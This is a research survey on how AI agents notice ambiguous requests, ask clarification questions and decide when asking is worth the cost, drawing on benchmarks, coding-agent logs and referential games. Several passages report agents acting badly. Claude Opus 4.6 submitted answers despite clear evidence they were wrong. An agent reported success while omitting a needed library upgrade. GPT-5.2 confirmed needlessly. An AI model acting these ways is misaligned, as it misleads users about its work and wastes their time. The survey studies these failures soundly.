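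Users did much of the work of repairing misunderstandings. They corrected or reworded an earlier request in roughly a fifth of their turns with chatbots, but in at most 7% of their turns with human assistants. In WildChat, users began 10.7% of sessions by restating a request from the previous half hour. Misunderstandings also tended to persist. The chance that a user's message signalled a misunderstanding was 12% at the start of a WildChat conversation, but 30% after a message that signalled one. An early failure may cause later ones, or some requests may be hard throughout.

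Shaikh and colleagues then trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on thousands of conversations to predict from a user's request alone, before the assistant answered, whether the user's next message would build on the answer, query it or correct it. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the trained model scored 0.61 and a prompted GPT-4o-mini scored 0.51. The wording of a request was therefore only a weak guide to whether the exchange would go wrong.

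The RIFTS test contains 1,740 real opening requests, drawn from the most confident correct predictions of a forecaster that predicts whether a request needs a follow-up or clarification question. A model scores a point if it asks a follow-up or clarification question when the request was forecast to need one, or if it answers directly when the request was forecast to need neither. Models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from random choice. They were right on 96% of the requests that needed no question and on 2% of the rest.

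The 2% figure probably overstates the problem. In RIFTS, the correct reply to "What causes tailbone pain?" is a clarification question, but many people would be content with a list of common causes. Llama 3.1 8B reached 54% when a forecaster specified which kind of question to ask. Since a forecaster of the same design had selected the test requests, some of that gain reflects agreement between two similar predictors.

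### People and models in matching games

A count of the questions two partners ask can't establish whether they end up understanding each other. Matching games come closer because they show whether the partners choose the same object.

In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) paired each of 40 people with GPT-4.1, released in April 2025. One partner, the helper, saw a pattern of four pieces and told the other, the worker, how to rebuild it from a set of 24, many of which looked alike. Half of the people were helpers, with GPT-4.1 as the worker, and the other half had the reverse roles. In half of the sessions, the helper also received a snapshot of the worker's board after each reported move. After a practice round, each pair solved four puzzles that used the same pieces in new positions.

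The pairs with GPT-4.1 solved more puzzles when the helper could see the board, as human pairs did in earlier work, but they didn't get better from one puzzle to the next. Human pairs who can't see each other's work usually ask and confirm more to compensate. Without the shared view, the pairs with GPT-4.1 asked for fewer clarifications and made fewer corrections, apparently because nothing on screen exposed their errors.

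The transcripts suggest why people stopped trying. One worker asked "is that right?" and the model replied that it couldn't see their progress, then moved on to the next piece. One helper told the model to rotate a piece by 90 degrees and had to repeat the instruction when the piece appeared in the next puzzle. Poelitz and colleagues count this as a forgotten correction, though a partner might reasonably start a new puzzle with each piece the right way up. People also adopted the model's vocabulary, calling pieces by software labels such as "ID16". All 40 participants worked with the model, so the comparison with human pairs relies on older experiments.

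Two other groups ran versions of the tangram experiment with human pairs as well as mixed ones. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) used actual tangrams and GPT-5, run in October 2025. Partners took turns describing one of ten figures for the other to pick from a grid. They couldn't discuss the description, but both learned after each choice whether it was right. Each figure came up five times.

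Human pairs improved from 81% correct to 93%, while their descriptions shrank from 20 words to six. Pairs of GPT-5 copies improved from 56% to 99%, but still used 56 words per description at the end. Mixed pairs, with one person and one copy of GPT-5, started at 54% and reached only about 70%. So human pairs and GPT-5 pairs could form conventions, but mixed pairs had trouble doing so.

Jones and colleagues found that people mostly described the figures by analogy, such as "the ice skater", while GPT-5 relied more on geometry. When its partner was a person, GPT-5 was no more likely to reuse a description that had worked than one that had failed. In a second experiment, they told the model to use short analogies and to shorten them as the game went on. Its messages became as short as people's, and 59% of its partners thought it was human. Pairs of a person and GPT-5 became slightly more accurate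 but were still much less accurate than pairs of people. This suggests that much of the difficulty came from the two sides seeing the figures differently, which a change of style can't fix.

In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026), 89 pairs could converse freely while a director described 12 pictures of baskets in order and a matcher picked them out from 16. The pairs covered every combination of human and AI, and each pair kept the same roles for four rounds. The AI was GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off.

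Human pairs improved their accuracy from 80% to over 90% while using fewer words. When GPT-5.2 directed a person, accuracy started at 85% and then fell by about 15 percentage points per round. After the first round, the model sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order, and it added new details to descriptions that had already worked. Some people asked clarifying questions at first and then gave up. When a person directed GPT-5.2, accuracy started lower than in any other pairing and didn't improve, even though these pairs wrote the most.

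GPT-5.2 checked understanding more than it needed to in this game. As matcher, it often repeated the director's whole description and asked for confirmation turn after turn, where human matchers wrote "got it". It had been instructed to confirm when necessary, but it confirmed whether or not it needed to. These checks looked like grounding but did little to catch errors, and the human partner had to spend time reading them.

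The table compares the mixed pairs in the three experiments with what human pairs normally do.

| What human pairs do | Poelitz and colleagues, GPT-4.1 | Jones and colleagues, GPT-5 | Zeng and colleagues, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make fewer errors with practice | No | Yes, but slowly | No, and much worse with an AI director |
| Use fewer words with practice | Human helpers did when they could see the board | Yes, but still about 30 words at the end | Descriptions shortened, but total words didn't clearly fall |
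| Settle on shared terms | Rarely, though people adopted the model's labels | Weakly | No |
| Check more when they can't see the work | No, they checked less | Not tested | Not tested |

Experiments with pairs of AI players have produced conflicting results. Jones's pairs improved almost to perfection, while Zeng's fell from 92% to 77%. The reasoning setting may explain part of the difference, since Jones allowed GPT-5 a little reasoning. When Zeng and colleagues turned reasoning on for GPT-5.2, its pairs finished between 92% and 100%, although the researchers ran each setting no more than twice. They saw no steady improvement across rounds and concluded that there was no sign of common ground. That seems fair, but the higher scores also suggest that the decline in their main experiment came partly from a model losing track of where it was in the task, which is different from failing to adapt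 to a partner.

Even when AI pairs succeed, they may not be adapting to each other. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) tests this with tangrams by comparing AI pairs with artificial pairs that have no shared history. It concludes that the agents succeed without forming agreements specific to a partner. Two copies of one model can describe a shape alike simply because they are copies, an advantage that a user and an agent don't have.

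### Coding agents in daily use

The largest body of data on working agents comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers the company's own commercial coding agent, Claude Code, between late 2025 and early 2026. In 500,000 interactive sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic also found that as tasks became more complex, the agent's questions increased faster than users' interruptions and outnumbered them.

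Anthropic also had Claude group the reasons for a sample of stops and interruptions. The table gives the five most common of each.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
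| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to carry on alone | 7% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 13% of the stops were to clarify a request. Offering a choice of approaches also reveals what the user wants, so on a generous count about half of the stops checked the user's goal. The reasons users interrupted suggest that some checks were missing. Missing context accounted for 32% of interruptions, and a timely question might have drawn out some of it. A question would have helped less with the 5% of interruptions in which users changed what they wanted.

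Anthropic takes the rise in questions as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but cautions against overstating this. Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Product features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude proposes a plan before changing anything, may affect the count, and complex tasks may offer more occasions for questions. Anthropic adds that the data come from one company's models and mostly from software work, and that Claude classified them. Privacy rules prevented staff from inspecting the underlying sessions.

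Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) report less flattering results in *SWE-chat*, a dataset of almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs, with data up to September 2026. Agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification. Users interrupted in 4.5% of turns and pushed back against the agent's output in 45.7%, often with a correction or a report that something had failed.

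The two accounts are compatible, because if users interrupt in one turn out of 20, an agent can ask more often than that and still ask rarely. About 69% of the SWE-chat data also comes from Claude Code. The high rate of pushback is harder to interpret, because it includes crash reports, and an agent can understand a request and still write a bug. Language models also rated 87.5% of the sessions at 50 or more out of 100 for success, so much of the friction was evidently recoverable. Developers who volunteer their logs are early adopters and may be more exacting than most.

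### Where developers want agents to check in

Logs record what users did but not which questions they would have welcomed. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers in August and September 2026. Most used several agents, with Claude Code the most common. Their main reasons for intervening had to do with what they had asked for:

- 65% intervened because the agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction;
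- 54% because it chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach;
- 51% because it changed more than they had requested;
- 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

One developer described the burden this way: "I end up spending more time explaining the codebase and correcting assumptions".

When asked where an agent should pause, 65% of the developers chose changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% chose ambiguous instructions. Their preferences were related to the problems they reported. Of those who had intervened because an agent misunderstood a task, 66% wanted a check-in when instructions were ambiguous, compared with 40% of the others. Of those who had stopped agents from changing too much, 59% wanted a check-in when the agent departed from its plan, compared with 34% of the others.

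Some of the 43% who didn't ask for a pause over ambiguous instructions may prefer the agent to make a sensible guess that they can correct. A single rule for when to ask would either annoy these developers or fail those who want the agent to pause. Wu and colleagues also found that 64% of developers often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. Approval given this way is poor evidence that the user and the agent agree. The figures are self-reported, and the sample doesn't represent developers in general.

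### The newest models

Tests from the second half of 2026 cover more recent models, mostly with software playing the user. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 74 web tasks, such as comparing products or sending a job offer. A language model rewrote each instruction as four different people might put it, including a retired person and a student, and then answered the agent's questions in character. The agents met 69% of the requirements with the original instructions and 44% with the rewritten ones.

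Each agent could ask up to five questions per task, but the nine agents asked only 609 in total, fewer than one for every four runs. Only 24% of those questions were about a requirement missing from the opening request, although the simulated user could supply missing details.

Asking more questions wouldn't have closed the gap alone. In 59.9% of the cases that lost points, the agent acted on something the user had raised and still got it wrong. Li and colleagues also required GPT-6 Astra to ask a clarification question, but this was not enough to recover the loss. Similarly, in the 2023 result with GPT-3.5, pushing the model to ask questions did little to make it ask about the right things.

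Some newer models do ask questions, though the setting makes a large difference. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its simulated office-work sessions. One question was whether to use fiscal or calendar figures for the first quarter.

An agent can also succeed without knowing what the user meant. *EgoUseBench* (November 2026) tests agents that see images from the user's point of view and choose items on websites. On 28 tasks with an ambiguous request, the model Terra chose the right item 23 times. In 20 of those successes, at least two items still fitted the request when Terra chose, and it had received an answer from the user in only one of those 20. A Gemini model chose while at least two items still fitted in 18 of its 21 successes. These guesses were usually right, so on these tasks a question would often have taken the user's time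 without changing the result. Guessing would be more worrying where a wrong choice has serious consequences, and checking only the final item doesn't show whether the agent understood the request or guessed correctly.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* that coding benchmarks across the field reduce each attempt to a pass or a fail and discard everything about how the user and the agent reached an understanding. They say such tests miss the "clarification spiral", in which an agent starts work on wrong assumptions, the user rejects the result and adds instructions, and new misunderstandings follow. Published logs such as SWE-chat now supply some of the open conversation data they found lacking.

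As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose scoring how closely the agent's interpretation of the task matches what the user intended, with people writing down the intended version. This score would expose an agent that passed by luck. An agent that found the fiscal calendar without telling anyone would still get full marks, because the score measures how closely the two interpretations match, not whether either party knows that they match.

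## Noticing that the goal is unclear

An agent has to notice that a request is unclear before it can check what the user means. The agent that assumed calendar quarters didn't notice that the user could have meant something else.

Some gaps in a request are harder for an agent to notice than others. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on underspecified requests, separates ambiguity, where a request has several reasonable readings, from missingness, where it omits a key requirement. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) points out that ambiguity tends to be easier to spot because the competing readings are present in the request. A missing requirement is harder to spot because nothing in the request points to it. Users rarely know what information the model lacks, and the model can assume a value and answer confidently.

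Gaps also differ in when they appear and who can fill them:

| Gap | In the quarterly report | When the agent can notice it | Who can fill it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A phrase has two readings | "Third quarter" | On reading the request | The agent, if it finds the fiscal calendar and evidence that the board follows it; otherwise the user |
| The request omits a choice | Whether to subtract refunds | On reaching the refunds in the ledger | Usually the user |
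| Two instructions conflict | The user wants no customer names, but the board's template has a column for them | On opening the template | The user |
| The agent lacks a fact | The exchange rate on 31 October | On converting foreign sales | The agent, by looking it up |

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) matches these causes to remedies. If an instruction has several valid readings, the agent should ask for clarification. If the agent lacks knowledge, it should look the fact up or defer to someone else. An agent that can tell only that it is unsure can't choose between these remedies. It may ask the user for an exchange rate, or search the company's files for a preference that only the user knows.

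### Comparing what each reading would produce

The main way to detect an unclear goal is to produce several interpretations or solutions and compare what they would do. *ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) applies this to code. It has a model write several programs from the same request, then runs them on the same inputs. If the outputs match, it treats the request as clear. Otherwise, it groups the programs by output, takes one from each group, and has the model use the differences to work out what to ask. For example, a request to sort a list might produce one program that sorts in ascending order and another that sorts in descending order.

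The method flagged 140 of 427 short programming problems. Ten people answered its questions, and the share of problems that GPT-4 solved rose from 71% to 81%. But these people had seen test cases with the expected outputs, so their answers were probably more exact than a typical user's.

Programs can also disagree because one of them has a bug, in which case the method asks about a request that was perfectly clear. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRA*, published in October, start from the question instead, and test whether its answer would change the program. Their method has four steps:

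1. **Find candidate questions.** The model lists questions about the request, each with two plausible answers. It repeats this, both with and without its earlier list in view, until two rounds in a row add nothing new or it reaches a limit.
2. **Drop needless questions.** The model removes questions that don't concern what the program must do, and questions that the request already answers. To count a question as answered, it has to cite the words that answer it.
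3. **Test whether the answer matters.** The model writes three programs for each of the two answers, and the method runs all six on at least seven shared inputs. An output counts only if two of the three programs for that answer agree on it. The question survives if the two answers lead to different agreed outputs on at least one input.
4. **Ask one question at a time.** After each reply, the model reconsiders which of the remaining questions still need the user. It stops when none do, or after five questions.

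An agent could do something similar with the quarterly report. It would total the sales for July to September and for August to October, find that the totals differ, and keep the question about which months to include. It would drop a question about whether to add up the figures in a spreadsheet or a script, because the total would be the same.

Fang and colleagues tested CONTRA on 419 underspecified programming requests, each with a reference list of questions worth asking, and on 80 complete requests. They scored it on precision, the share of its questions that matched a reference question it hadn't already asked, and on recall, the share of reference questions it asked. F1 combines the two and is low if either is low. The table compares CONTRA's F1 with that of ClarifyGPT, of a model that decides for itself whether to ask, and of Ask-or-Assume, which adds a second agent to review that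 decision.

| Model | Model decides | Ask-or-Assume | ClarifyGPT | CONTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.9% | 17.1% | 19.9% | 35.4% |
| Grok 4.5 | 23.1% | 29.2% | 20.9% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 24.1% | 25.5% | 23.5% | 42.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 37.6% | 17.1% | 50.5% |
| Average | 25.3% | 27.3% | 20.4% | 41.2% |

Left to decide for itself, GPT-5.5 asked mostly good questions (59% precision) but far too few (15% recall). ClarifyGPT with GPT-5-mini covered more of the reference questions (37% recall), but most of what it asked didn't match them (14% precision). CONTRA did better on both measures on average but still missed 62% of the reference questions.

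Within about four rounds, the models had listed most of the reference questions along with many others, so the harder part was choosing which to ask. With GPT-5-mini, precision fell from 36% to 28% without the six-program test, and to 26% without the check on whether the request already answered the question. Careful reading therefore improved precision at least as much as running code did. This is encouraging for tasks like the quarterly report, which are harder to test automatically.

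Better questions led to only slightly better programs. With GPT-5.5, 64.6% of the final programs passed their tests under CONTRA, compared with 62.5% when the model decided for itself. A question helps only if the model would otherwise have guessed wrong and can use the answer correctly. The six-program test also requires many checks. A version that tested a question only when the model was about to ask it needed 66% to 96% fewer checks, but with Gemini 3.1 Pro its F1 fell from 50% to 36%.

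Fang and colleagues also compared CONTRA with two full coding agents, Claude Code and OpenHands, using the same small open model for all three. CONTRA's F1 was 19.9%, about twice that of either agent. CONTRA and Claude Code each asked a needless question on 5% of the complete requests, compared with 32.5% for OpenHands.

An agent can also look for gaps in finished work by listing the decisions it made without the user. Fang and colleagues built a plugin for Claude Code that has a separate model review the request and the code changes without seeing the agent's report. Across 40 small tasks, 116 of the 262 decisions the plugin listed appeared only in this separate review. In one demonstration, the user asked for support for Brotli, a compression format. The agent added it and reported success, but didn't mention that Brotli support needed a newer version of a library than the package required.

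### Why confidence is a weak signal

Comparing samples reveals a gap only if the samples differ. If the agent drafted the quarterly report ten times and covered July to September every time, it would probably report high confidence.

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested 16 measures of uncertainty on five models, including GPT-4.1. Some measures used the probabilities that the model gave to its words, others used agreement between samples, and one used the model's stated confidence. The study used 539 factual questions, each in three versions: one with a single correct answer, one with several acceptable answers, and one that lacked context anyone would need to answer it.

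The models almost never asked for clarification. They picked one reading and answered consistently, so their uncertainty was lower on unclear questions than on questions they got wrong. All 16 uncertainty measures were worse at separating good answers from bad ones when the test included unclear questions. On a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect, the score for stated confidence fell from 0.61 to 0.42, though it was still the best measure for two of the models. Most of the evidence comes from older models without step-by-step reasoning, but a smaller check with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 also found a decline.

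*What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) explains one cause of missed ambiguity by separating the ambiguity in a question from the ambiguity that a given model can recognise. For example, "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" has two answers: Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. A model that knows only one of the films can't find the second reading, however often it tries.

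Tang and colleagues propose a way to measure which readings of a question a model has available. The model lists every plausible answer, then writes a more specific question for each one, such as "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 film?". It answers each specific question several times, and the method keeps the answers that the model gives consistently. The method recovered the model's available answers better than the alternatives in seven of twelve combinations of model and dataset. However, it can't find a reading that the model never lists or distinguish knowledge from an error that the model repeats every time.

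A current model surely knows that many companies have their own fiscal year, so the agent in the example probably knew enough to see the other reading but didn't think of it while doing the task. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) found a similar pattern. Models often recognised that a question was ambiguous when asked to analyse it, but rarely asked for clarification when told to answer it. An agent may therefore find more gaps by listing the possible meanings of a request as a separate step than by attempting the task ten times. Consulting more copies of the same model is less promising, since they can all make the same mistake and appear to confirm each other.

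If the sampled answers differ, the agent still has to work out why. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) had a second model read the answers and judge whether the disagreement came from an unclear question or from missing knowledge. Clarifying the questions the second model labelled unclear greatly reduced the first model's uncertainty, which suggests many of the labels were right.

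Agents are also poor judges of whether they will succeed. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents halfway through long tasks gave an average confidence of 77%, but only 31% of the tasks succeeded. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found that coding agents with success rates between 22% and 35% also overestimated their chances. In one example, an agent estimated a 72% chance of success before anyone had written any code, partly because it considered the issue "clear and well-defined".

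Even good calibration wouldn't be enough to identify unclear requests. An agent that succeeds on 30% of tasks and always reports 30% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its score is the same for clear and unclear requests. An agent may also report low confidence because it is unsure how to do a task, even when it knows what the user wants.

In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had agents score their confidence in an action separately from how incomplete the request was. Before each action, the agent rated the request from 0 for fully specified to 1 for missing critical details, and had to ask the user for clarification if the rating reached 0.5. Matsnev tested five models on a simulated shopping site and in a simulated household, and removed details from half of the requests, leaving some like "put a mug somewhere". In the household, the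 F1 score for asking on the right tasks, averaged over the models, was 73% higher than with a single confidence score.

The ratings were unreliable, though. On the shopping tasks, GLM-4.7 reached an F1 of 0.76 and GPT-5.1 only 0.15. On the household tasks, GPT-5.1's F1 fell from 0.64 to 0.07 when Matsnev raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75. A developer would have to set the threshold separately for each model and task. Robotics researchers use a statistical method called conformal prediction for a similar purpose. Agents that had to give the extra rating also completed slightly fewer tasks (27.0%) than agents using the simplest method (28.6%). Matsnev thinks this is because they spent some of their reasoning on whether the request was complete.

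### Gaps that appear during the work

Most of these tests put the gap in the opening request. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, study gaps that agents mostly discover after they start. They took 300 tasks from two existing tests, half of them changes to large codebases and half database questions that the agent answers by writing a query in the language SQL. Annotators then added three to five "blockers" to each task, 1,131 in total. There are three types:

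- **Missing information (42%).** A question asks for the number of "quick pit stops" in a race, but nothing defines how short a quick stop is.
- **Ambiguous requests (36%).** A question asks about "countries in the Middle East", and people disagree about which countries to include.
- **Contradictory information (22%).** A question asks about schools in northern California but names schools in the south.

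An agent can ask about a blocker through a tool that stands in for a knowledgeable colleague. A language model compares the question with a list of blockers and gives the answer if the question targets one of them. Otherwise the tool replies "irrelevant question".

Trinh and colleagues tested whether agents had to explore to find the blockers by giving Claude Opus 4.6 the database questions and the asking tool but no access to the databases or their documentation. It found 11% of the blockers, compared with 61% when it could explore. The drop was smallest for contradictions, which often appear in the wording of the task. An agent that asks all its questions before exploring would therefore miss most of the blockers.

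Trinh and colleagues score the agent's questions with a measure they call Ask-F1. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a blocker, and recall is the share of blockers that the agent asks about:

Ask-F1 = (2 × precision × recall) / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five blockers and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which each resolve a different blocker. Its recall is 4/5, or 80%, but its precision is 4/50, or 8%. Its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88, or 14.5%, so the agent can't earn a good score by asking about everything.

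The next table gives results for four models at or near the frontier in early 2026. A model passes a task if at least one of its three attempts is correct.

| Task and model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL: GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| SQL: GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
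| SQL: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| SQL: Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Code: GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| Code: GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Code: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Code: Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

Every model did far worse when it had to find the gaps itself, and none found even 40% of the blockers in the coding tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models have learned so many common coding patterns that they fill gaps with standard solutions without detecting the gaps. Database questions depend more on an organisation's own definitions, so a missing definition is easier to notice.

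Trinh and colleagues also had a language model classify more than 3,600 failures, and the model families failed in different ways. Reasoning from wrong beliefs accounted for 76% to 89% of the two GPT models' logic failures on the database tasks. These models asked fewer than two questions per task, and having a tool for asking barely changed how they failed. Claude Opus 4.6 was better at noticing problems but often didn't act on them. Even with the tool, in 8 of the 20 database failures classed as misaligned, it submitted an answer despite clear evidence that the answer was wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per database task, many of them too broad. The tool made it less likely to stall, but it then tended to act incorrectly. Some of these categories contain only about 20 cases, so the exact percentages matter less than the general pattern.

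The pass rates exaggerate how much harm a missed question usually does. Trinh and colleagues kept a task only if models almost never passed it without asking, and they rejected any blocker that an agent could guess or look up, so every answer was essential. If the chances were independent, an agent with a 61% chance of finding each of four blockers would find all four in only about 14% of attempts. It would do so at least once in three attempts about 36% of the time, which is close to Claude's 39% on the database tasks. In ordinary work, a report with one wrong assumption may still be useful, and some guesses turn out to be right. The simulated colleague is also unusually strict, since it answers only one part of a question that covers two blockers, while a real colleague would probably answer both.

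### Changing the instructions and the model

Commercial coding agents had the same problem in the spring of 2026. Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Dynamics*, ran HiL-Bench tasks in several products with their default settings. Codex with GPT-5.5 passed 7% and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 passed 3%. Customised instructions raised these rates to 53% and 15%. Codex responded most to being told that it would fail the task unless it asked questions, which raised its questions per attempt from 0.5 to 4.7. The order in which the same model explored, asked and wrote also varied between products, so the failure patterns don't depend on the model alone.

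Claude Code responded more to stricter limits on when it could skip a question. The original instructions let it skip one if it believed the codebase contained the answer. It did better when a new rule said that even an implicit answer in the code wasn't good enough. This suggests that it often noticed missing information but wrongly concluded that it could find it in the code. But the rule suits HiL-Bench unusually well, because the answers are never in the codebase. In ordinary work, the same rule would make an agent ask the user about many things it could easily find itself.

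Newer models do much better. In early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard with 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3% and Grok 4.7 with 76.0%. These appear to be pass rates over three attempts, since the scores for GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 match their combined pass rates in the original paper. The two sets of results aren't fully comparable, because some older models now score higher than they did in the paper. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, went from 24% to 38%. Even measured from 38%, the best score has about doubled.

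The original finding that no frontier model comes close to its full-information performance is therefore probably out of date. Some of the gain may come from training for this kind of task, because 200 of the 300 tasks are public and Trinh and colleagues had already shown that a smaller model could learn to ask better questions. A pass rate also doesn't show how many needless questions a model asked before passing. HiL-Bench can't measure how often a model interrupts a user whose request was already complete, because every task has at least three gaps.

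## Weighing a question against its cost

An agent that has noticed a gap still has to decide whether to ask about it. Every question takes some of the user's time, and many wrong guesses are cheap to fix. In the simplest case, the decision depends on three quantities:

- p, the probability that the agent's best guess is right;
- L, the loss if the guess is wrong;
- c, the cost of asking.

An agent that goes ahead on its best guess will be wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is (1 − p)L. If it asks instead, and the reply settles the matter, it pays c and avoids that loss. It should therefore ask when:

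(1 − p)L > c

Suppose the agent with the quarterly report thinks it 70% likely that the user means calendar quarters. A report on the wrong months would waste 40 minutes of the user's time, and answering a question would take 3. The expected loss from going ahead is 0.3 × 40 = 12 minutes, so the agent should ask. If it were 95% sure, the expected loss would be 0.05 × 40 = 2 minutes, and it should proceed.

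The break-even point is p = 1 − c/L, or 92.5% in this example. No single confidence threshold suits every task, because the break-even point would be 70% if the mistake took 10 minutes to fix and 99.25% if it took 400.

### Poor replies, lookups and irreversible actions

Users don't always give a reply that settles the matter. If they do with probability r, and the agent otherwise falls back on its guess, the question is worth r(1 − p)L. At p = 0.7, a question with a 50% chance of a useful reply is worth 6 minutes, so the agent should still ask. With a 20% chance, it is worth 2.4 minutes, less than it costs.

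A reply can also be wrong, perhaps because the user misread the question. If the agent always follows the reply, and the reply is wrong with probability e, the question is worth (1 − p − e)L. At p = 0.9, a question is worth 4 minutes if the reply is certain to be right, but only 2 minutes if the reply has a 5% chance of being wrong.

The agent may be able to look the answer up instead, which can be worthwhile even when asking isn't. Suppose searching the company's files causes a delay equivalent to half a minute of the user's time and has a 60% chance of settling which months apply. At p = 0.7, searching first and asking only if the search fails loses the user 0.5 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.7 minutes on average, compared with 3 for asking straight away. At p = 0.95, searching first and guessing if the search fails loses 0.5 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.3 minutes on average, compared with 2 for guessing at once.

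Irreversible actions make L much larger. If the agent emails the report to the board, the user can't undo a mistake with 40 minutes of corrections. Suppose the user would give up 2,000 minutes to avoid sending the board wrong figures. Even at 95% confidence, the expected loss is 100 minutes, and acting without asking breaks even only at 99.85% confidence. Agents can't judge their own confidence that finely, and they tend to overestimate their chances of success. For such actions, always requiring the user's approval is safer than relying on a calculation. The agent can also reduce L by making the action reversible, for example by saving the email as a draft.

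### Acting, asking or doing nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) develops a similar rule for software that offers help unprompted. Its example is LookOut, a program that ran alongside Microsoft Outlook. When the user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to schedule something. It could then do nothing, ask whether they wanted an appointment, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment for them to edit.

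Horvitz gives each option one utility for when the user wants the help and another for when they don't. An option's expected utility is the average of the two, weighted by the probability p that the user wants the help. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| LookOut's choice | User wants an appointment | User doesn't want one |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 |

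Asking is better than doing nothing when 0.9p + 0.7(1 − p) exceeds 0.4p + 1.0(1 − p), which is when p is above 37.5%. Comparing acting with asking in the same way gives a second threshold of about 83%. LookOut should do nothing below the lower threshold, ask between the two, and act above the higher one.

The thresholds depend on the user's situation. Unwanted help bothers people more when they are concentrating on another task. If the utility of unwanted help fell from 0.2 to 0, LookOut would need to be 87.5% sure before acting. A rushed user loses more when needed help doesn't arrive, so LookOut should step in at a lower probability. Users could set the utilities themselves, or just choose the two thresholds. That flexibility would suit the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues, who disagreed about whether an agent should pause over ambiguous instructions.

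Doing nothing makes less sense when the user has delegated a task, but an agent can still leave alone anything they didn't request. An agent that finds an error in last year's report could correct it, ask about it, or do nothing.

Horvitz also recommends doing less when uncertain, but doing it correctly. When LookOut couldn't identify a meeting's date, it showed the most relevant week. Similarly, the report agent could give separate columns for July, August, September and October. The user could then get either quarter's total in about two minutes. At p = 0.7, the expected loss would fall to 0.6 minutes, and the question would no longer be worth asking.

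### Whether the answer would change anything

The value of information is the expected improvement in the outcome from learning something before acting. It extends the simple rule to cases with many possible goals, actions and questions. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had a language model estimate it as follows:

1. The model gives a probability to each goal the user might have.
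2. It finds the action with the highest expected utility under those probabilities.
3. For each question it could ask, it predicts the possible answers, revises the probabilities after each answer, and finds the best action again.
4. It averages the improvement over the possible answers and subtracts the cost of asking. If any question comes out above zero, the agent asks the best one. Otherwise it acts.

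When there are two readings and the reply settles which is correct, this reduces to the simple rule. Under the fuller version, a question has no value if every answer would lead to the same action, however uncertain the agent is.

Other methods rank questions by information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the user's goal, as in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026). This can favour the wrong question. Suppose the agent is 90% sure which months the user means but has no idea whether they want the table above or below the summary. Asking about the table would provide one bit of information, and asking about the months only 0.47 bits. But the user can move a table in 30 seconds, so asking about it saves them an average of 15 seconds, while asking about the months saves an average of 4 minutes.

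Dong and colleagues tested their method on four tasks, without human users:

- guessing which of 100 animals the other player has in mind, worth 1 point;
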